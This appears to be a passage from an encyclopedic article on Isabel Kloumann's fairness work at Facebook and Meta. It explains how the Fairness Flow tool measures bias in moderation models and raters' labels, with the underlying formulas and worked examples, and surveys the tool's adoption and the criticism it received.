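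In 2020 SAIL merged with a team working on data privacy to form Responsible AI. Kloumann's best-known credential appears in a PowerToFly speaker biography, which says Kloumann founded "the Responsible AI Fairness team in 2018", two years before Responsible AI existed under that name. The biography probably uses the later name for the fairness work that began inside SAIL. Hao's account doesn't contradict this, but it names Quiñonero as SAIL's creator, so Kloumann's claim is to founding the fairness team and not the larger group.

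Sources differ in whom they credit for the tool. Hao calls it "Kloumann's original tool", while the company's 2021 post attributes it to Facebook AI. Kloumann was clearly central to it from the start, but it is unclear how many others worked on the first version.

### Job titles

Press reports in 2018 gave Kloumann different titles. The Ringer and the HubSpot article used "data scientist", while Quartz, Madhyamam and Digital Watch's *Facebook outlines its work on preventing bias in AI* used "research scientist". Madhyamam and Digital Watch both relied on CNET, so they are not independent sources for the title. Hao also used "research scientist" in 2021. The University of Vermont had announced Kloumann's original job as a data scientist position, so Kloumann may have changed titles, or reporters may have treated the two as interchangeable.

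Kloumann signed the post of 31 March 2021 as Research Science Manager, alongside Jonathan Tannen, a Research Engineering Manager. They used the same titles on a shorter version for the company's newsroom. In *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone*, they described the Fairness team's task as helping product teams decide what fairness means for their products and how to measure it.

In June 2021, Facebook set out five areas for its work on responsible AI: privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance (Facebook, 2021). Kloumann's team worked mainly on fairness and inclusion. The PowerToFly biography also gives the title Research Science Manager and adds that Kloumann supported both fairness engineering and AI research. The biography is undated, but it must be from October 2021 or later because it calls the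 company Meta, the name Facebook adopted that month.

### After 2021

Meta broke up the Responsible AI team in November 2023. CoinGeek's *Meta shuts down its responsible AI team following internal restructuring* cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the members would move to the company's generative AI and infrastructure groups. TweakTown's *Meta dissolves its team focussing on responsible AI development* says The Information had seen an internal post about the change. These accounts cover the team as a whole and don't establish where Kloumann went or whether the Fairness team stayed together in some form.

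It is unclear what position Kloumann holds now. The latest dated source for a job title is the March 2021 post, and the undated biography gives the same title at some point after Facebook became Meta.

Among the risks of AI, Kloumann's talk and posts mostly cover bias. The longer 2021 post covers the widest range. In it, Kloumann and Tannen listed data privacy, security, misinformation, polarization and financial scams as areas where Facebook's systems could affect people, and acknowledged that researchers had "only just begun" to develop ways of dealing with them. These are harms from systems already in use. They did not discuss the possibility that people might lose control of more capable systems, but they were writing for their employer, so the post is a poor guide to what either of them privately thought about that possibility.

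## How Kloumann's team measured fairness in Facebook's systems

Most public knowledge of how Fairness Flow works comes from two documents that Facebook published in March 2021, nearly three years after Kloumann announced the tool at F8. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) sets out the reasoning and the mathematics. Kloumann is one of its sixteen authors, who are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. The other document is a post about the tool itself by Kloumann and Jonathan Tannen.

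### Separating values from measurement

The paper's main example is a system that removes posts for bullying. Raters decide whether posts break the platform's rule, and a model learns from their labels. The model then removes the most obvious cases by itself and passes other suspicious posts to the raters. Bakalar and colleagues sort questions about the fairness of such a system into three levels:

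- *Product* questions concern what the system is for and whose interests it should favour. Should software remove posts before a person has looked at them?
- *Policy* questions concern the rules. What counts as bullying, and should it matter which group the victim belongs to?
- *Implementation* questions concern whether the raters and the model apply those rules evenly.

Only the implementation questions can be answered by measurement. Kloumann's team kept them separate from questions about policy and a product's purpose because a statistical definition of fairness usually contains a judgement about whose interests count, and engineers who pick a formula can make that judgement without noticing. Separating the questions also makes it clear who has to act. Engineers can retrain a model, but policy staff have to fix a badly written rule, and only a product's leaders can change its purpose.

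### How costs determine a threshold

A removal system can make two kinds of error. A false positive removes a harmless post, and a false negative leaves a harmful one up. Suppose a false negative is $c$ times as bad as a false positive, and a post has probability $p$ of breaking the rule. Removing it has an expected cost of $1-p$, and leaving it up has an expected cost of $cp$. Removal is the better choice when

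$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

For a spam filter, a platform might decide that a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a missed piece of spam. Then $c$ is 0.1, and the filter should remove a post only if it is at least 91% likely to be spam.

The choice of $c$ is a value judgement, which Kloumann's team leaves to the product and policy levels. Once someone has chosen it, the formula sets the threshold, regardless of the group's overall rate of violations. The paper's central principle is therefore that if each kind of error is equally harmful whichever group it affects, the same threshold should apply to both groups, even if one breaks the rule more often. If a platform decides that wrongful removals do more harm to one group, the thresholds should differ.

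When nobody chose the costs openly, the team can also work backwards by measuring the threshold a system applies to each group and calculating the costs that would justify it.

### What Fairness Flow takes in and reports

The core of the tool is a library in the programming language Python. The table summarizes the description in Facebook's post.

| | Test of a model | Test of raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
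| Input | Predictions, labels, group membership, sampling weights | Labels, ground truth, group membership, sampling weights |
| Measured for each group | Number of examples; accuracy in classifying or ranking; systematic over- or underprediction | False positive and false negative rates; share of posts labelled as violations; difficulty of the content; threshold the raters applied |

Group membership might mean gender or age. Sampling weights correct for how the testers picked their examples. If the testers deliberately included many rare violations, each one has to count for less. Engineers also enter the type of model and the measures they want. They get a report with the figures, their statistical uncertainty and an explanation of how to read them. They can also have the tool repeat the measurements while the model is in use.

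A gap between groups is a reason to investigate, but it may turn out to be harmless. Kloumann and Tannen called Fairness Flow a diagnostic tool that could not resolve fairness concerns on its own. Engineers who find a problem might collect more representative data or try a simpler or more complex model.

### Testing a model at the removal threshold

For models that make yes-or-no decisions, Bakalar and colleagues use a measure they call *prevalence at the threshold*, which detects whether a model applies different standards to different groups. Kloumann and Tannen do not use that name, but they include applying different standards in their definition of model bias.

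Suppose a platform removes every post that a model scores at 0.9 or above. A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance that the post breaks the rule, so the team checks what share of posts right at the cut-off actually do. If that share were 80% for group A and 65% for group B, the platform would be removing group B's posts on weaker evidence, even though both groups face the same cut-off.

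To justify this, wrongly removing a post would have to be four times as bad as missing a violation for posts from A (80/20), but only about 1.9 times as bad for posts from B (65/35). If nobody at the platform meant to give A's posts extra protection, the model needs attention.

In practice, hardly any post scores exactly 0.9, so the team has to use posts with nearby scores. A plain average would come out too low. Bullying is rare and low scores are more common than high ones, so most of the nearby posts lie below the cut-off. The team instead fits a straight line,

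$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1(s_i - t) + \epsilon_i$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if post $i$ breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, $s_i$ is its score, $t$ is the cut-off and $\epsilon_i$ is the error. Posts closest to the cut-off get the most weight. The height of the line at the cut-off, $\beta_0$, is the estimate.

Prevalence at the threshold covers only borderline posts, so it can miss a serious problem. Suppose 80% of posts at the cut-off are violations in both groups, but most of A's removed posts have a 99% chance of being violations, while most of B's are barely above the cut-off. About 1% of A's removals would then be mistakes, compared with nearly 20% of B's. This could happen if the training data included little of B's dialect. Prevalence at the threshold would show no difference between the groups, but Fairness Flow's separate accuracy measures should reveal one, which is a good reason to run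 both.

### Why the team did not equalize error rates

Many researchers define a fair model as one with the same error rates for every group. Bakalar and colleagues argue against this definition with a hypothetical doctor who thinks that missing a cancer is four times as bad as giving needless chemotherapy, and so should treat anyone whose risk is above 20%. The patients fall into four risk levels, 10%, 16%, 25% and 50%, and the doctor treats the top two levels for both women and men. But more of the men are at the lower levels, so the doctor misses three of the men's seven cancers (43%) and two of the women's nine (22%).

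The doctor could almost close that gap by no longer treating the women at 25% risk, which would raise the share of missed cancers among women to 44%. This would help no men, and it would leave two more women with an untreated cancer. Six other women would avoid needless chemotherapy, but by the doctor's own weighting, women as a group would be worse off.

Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Jon Kleinberg, Kloumann's doctoral adviser, and Manish Raghavan, one of the paper's authors, had helped prove that when groups differ in how often they break a rule, no imperfect model can both give accurate probabilities for each group and have equal error rates across them.

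Kloumann's team also raises objections to equalizing error rates that are specific to moderation. Doing so would usually mean a more lenient threshold for the group that posts more bullying, as if bullying mattered less when it came from that group. Error rates also depend on posts that nobody would argue about. If a platform wrongly removes 50 of a group's 1,000 harmless posts, the false positive rate is 5%. If the group then posts 1,000 birthday greetings, none of which are removed, the rate falls to 2.5%, even though the platform treats every other post as before.

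Bullies could exploit this. Suppose a system misses 30 of a group's 100 bullying posts, a false negative rate of 30%. If the group adds 200 crude insults that the system always catches, the rate drops to 10%. A system that had to hold the rate at 30% would then have to let through 90 of the group's 300 bullying posts. The numbers are invented, but the argument comes from the paper and is convincing for moderation. It assumes that the labels are right about which group posts more bullying.

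### Testing the raters

The team checked the labels by comparing raters' decisions with an expert's on the same posts. Unlike the happiness ratings in Kloumann's first study, these decisions have a ground truth, which is the written policy as an expert applies it.

The method comes from *Signal Detection Theory*, which dates from the 1940s and 1950s and has been useful for studying radar operators and medical diagnosis. It assumes that a rater who reads a post builds up an impression of how strongly the evidence points to a violation. This impression is the signal, and the rater reports a violation when it exceeds some threshold $t$. Signals from harmless posts follow a bell curve centred on 0. Signals from violating posts follow a curve of the same width centred on $d'$, so a larger $d'$ means that the rater can tell the two apart more easily. The false positive rate (FPR) and false negative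 rate (FNR) are enough to find both numbers:

$$t = \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR}), \qquad d' = t - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FNR})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The next table applies the formulas to invented figures.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations the raters catch | 84% | 69% |
| Harmless posts they call violations | 16% | 7% |
| Skill, $d'$ | 1.99 | 1.97 |
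| Threshold, $t$ | 0.99 | 1.48 |

The raters catch a smaller share of the violations in B's posts, which makes them seem worse at handling those posts, but they also raise false alarms less often, which makes them seem better. According to the theory, they are about equally skilled with both groups but want stronger evidence before they call one of B's posts a violation. They therefore treat B's posts more leniently, and the people B's members bully get less protection.

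There is a further step before anyone can call this bias, because the same evidence is less convincing when violations are rare. If $\phi$ is the share of a group's posts that break the rule, the probability of a violation at the raters' threshold is

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\,e^{-td'+d'^2/2}}$$

If $\phi$, the share of posts that break the rule, is 10% in both groups, the raters act on a post once its probability of breaking the rule reaches 10% for A and 23% for B, which is a double standard. But if only about 4% of B's posts break the rule, the threshold for B is also 10%, and the raters are holding both groups to the same standard. So the error rates cannot show whether the raters treat the groups equally without a good estimate of how common violations are in each group.

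Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Two bell curves are a poor description if many posts are truly ambiguous. A low $d'$ is also hard to interpret, since the posts may be difficult or the raters may be rushing because they don't care about mistakes that affect that group. Kloumann and Tannen also concede that expert labels can contain biases. If the experts and the raters both mistake B's slang for abuse, comparing their labels will not reveal the mistake.

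### How widely Facebook used the tool

In July 2020, an outside audit of Facebook, Relman Colfax's *Civil Rights Audit Final Report*, found that Fairness Flow was still a voluntary pilot that some teams could not access and that Facebook had applied only a limited number of times. These findings are hard to reconcile with Kloumann's statement at F8 two years earlier that any engineer could use it.

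The audit describes one real use of Fairness Flow, during India's 2019 general election. Facebook built a model to find political posts that human reviewers should check for interference, and used the tool to compare the model's accuracy across languages and regions. If the model underestimated the risk in one language, Facebook would assign too few reviewers to posts in that language. The auditors relied on Facebook's account and said they could not judge whether its fairness pilots worked. They wanted testing to be mandatory for every team that builds models.

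By March 2021, product teams across the company could use the tool. In Facebook's post, Kloumann and Tannen wrote that Instagram had begun to include the tool's results in "model cards", documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs. Instagram aimed to have cards for all its models by the end of 2022, they wrote. Facebook had also started to use the tool on its advertising system. But use was still optional, and the company had no date for its goal of requiring fairness assessments.

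The tool also could not analyse every type of model. It worked best on models that learn from labelled examples, and it could test labels only where there was enough ground truth. Bakalar and colleagues had no settled method for systems in which several models interact. Such a system may treat a group badly even if each model passes its own test. They also had no data on some groups, because internet platforms rarely collect or infer users' race, religion or sexual orientation.

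### Criticism from outside

Facebook (2021) introduced the paper on 11 March, the day Karen Hao's critical article appeared in MIT Technology Review. *Facebook's feckless Fairness Flow won't fix its broken AI* (The Next Web, 2021) mentions an allegation that the company timed the paper to coincide with Hao's article.

Hao reported that Fairness Flow came with four definitions of fairness, and that nobody enforced the guidance on when to use which. According to a case study on political bias in the tool's documentation, a fair model should flag more conservative posts if conservatives post more misinformation, and more liberal posts if liberals do. Members of the policy team under Joel Kaplan, a Facebook vice president, took fairness to mean that models should not affect conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher told Hao that a medical misinformation detector had noticeably reduced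 the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, but that Kaplan's team would not allow its use until the researchers removed the difference in its effect on conservatives and liberals.

A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied that there was a pattern of such behaviour. Many of the incidents also predate the adoption of Fairness Flow, and the magazine corrected a line suggesting that Kaplan had used it, so the incidents are poor evidence that the tool failed. They are better evidence of a gap in the paper, whose method depends on someone making the value judgements openly and getting colleagues to follow them. The paper leaves a detailed account of how to do that in a large company to future work.

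Ellery Roberts Biddle of Ranking Digital Rights, a nonprofit, asked Hao whether recommending extremist groups would be fair as long as everyone got the recommendation. In the paper's terms, this is a product question, and Fairness Flow can't be used to answer it.

Two researchers criticized the tool in VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient*, published the same day as Kloumann and Tannen's post. Mike Cook of Queen Mary University of London said the post contained "very little information" about what the tool did. The paper had already given the formulas, but neither document includes any measurements from a real Facebook system, so outsiders could not tell whether the tool had made anything fairer.

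Cook's larger objection was that a model trained on biased data can pass the test. If mostly men click on advertisements for technology jobs, a model that shows those jobs mostly to men is consistent with its data. The label test would not detect this bias, because the record of clicks is accurate. Bakalar and colleagues knew of the problem and cite a healthcare algorithm that used patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, who tended to incur lower costs when equally ill. But they treat the choice of what to predict as separate from label bias, so Cook's objection remains unanswered.

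Meta later dealt with this problem differently in advertising. Under a settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta (2023) began to use a system that compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the audience the advertiser selected, and adjusts delivery when their demographics differ too much. It planned to extend the system to job and credit advertisements. This approach is close to the equal-shares rule that Kloumann's team rejected for moderation. The two positions are compatible, since people have a claim to hear about jobs but no similar claim to an equal rate of removals. However, Meta could not have determined from measurements which rule to use in each case.

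Os Keyes of the University of Washington called Fairness Flow "a very standard process" and asked where Facebook's experts came from, since raters in Dubai, Germany and Kosovo might disagree about what is accurate. The paper acknowledges that expert labels can be biased but does not say where the experts came from. Keyes also doubted whether the tool could handle people who belong to several groups at once. The paper allows for comparisons between these intersecting groups, although smaller groups have fewer posts, which makes the results less certain. Keyes complained that Facebook did not make everyone use the tool, and no one disputed that fact.

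### After 2021

Facebook made some progress on the missing data. In November 2021, *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race* (Alao, Bogen and colleagues, 2021) described methods that Meta was piloting to measure differences by race in the US while protecting privacy. Tannen was a co-author. By January 2023, the company had launched a survey on Instagram that split each person's answer among several organizations so that none of them, including Meta, could read it.

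Meta's review of its fairness work that month does not mention Fairness Flow. After breaking up the Responsible AI team later that year, the company said the former members would keep working in their new groups to prevent harms from AI, according to Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023). The OECD's *Fairness Flow*, an entry in an online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, repeats the 2021 description, so it isn't evidence that Meta still uses the tool. There appears to be no public statement from 2025 or 2026 that it does. Engineers may have kept the tool, renamed it or built parts of it into something else.
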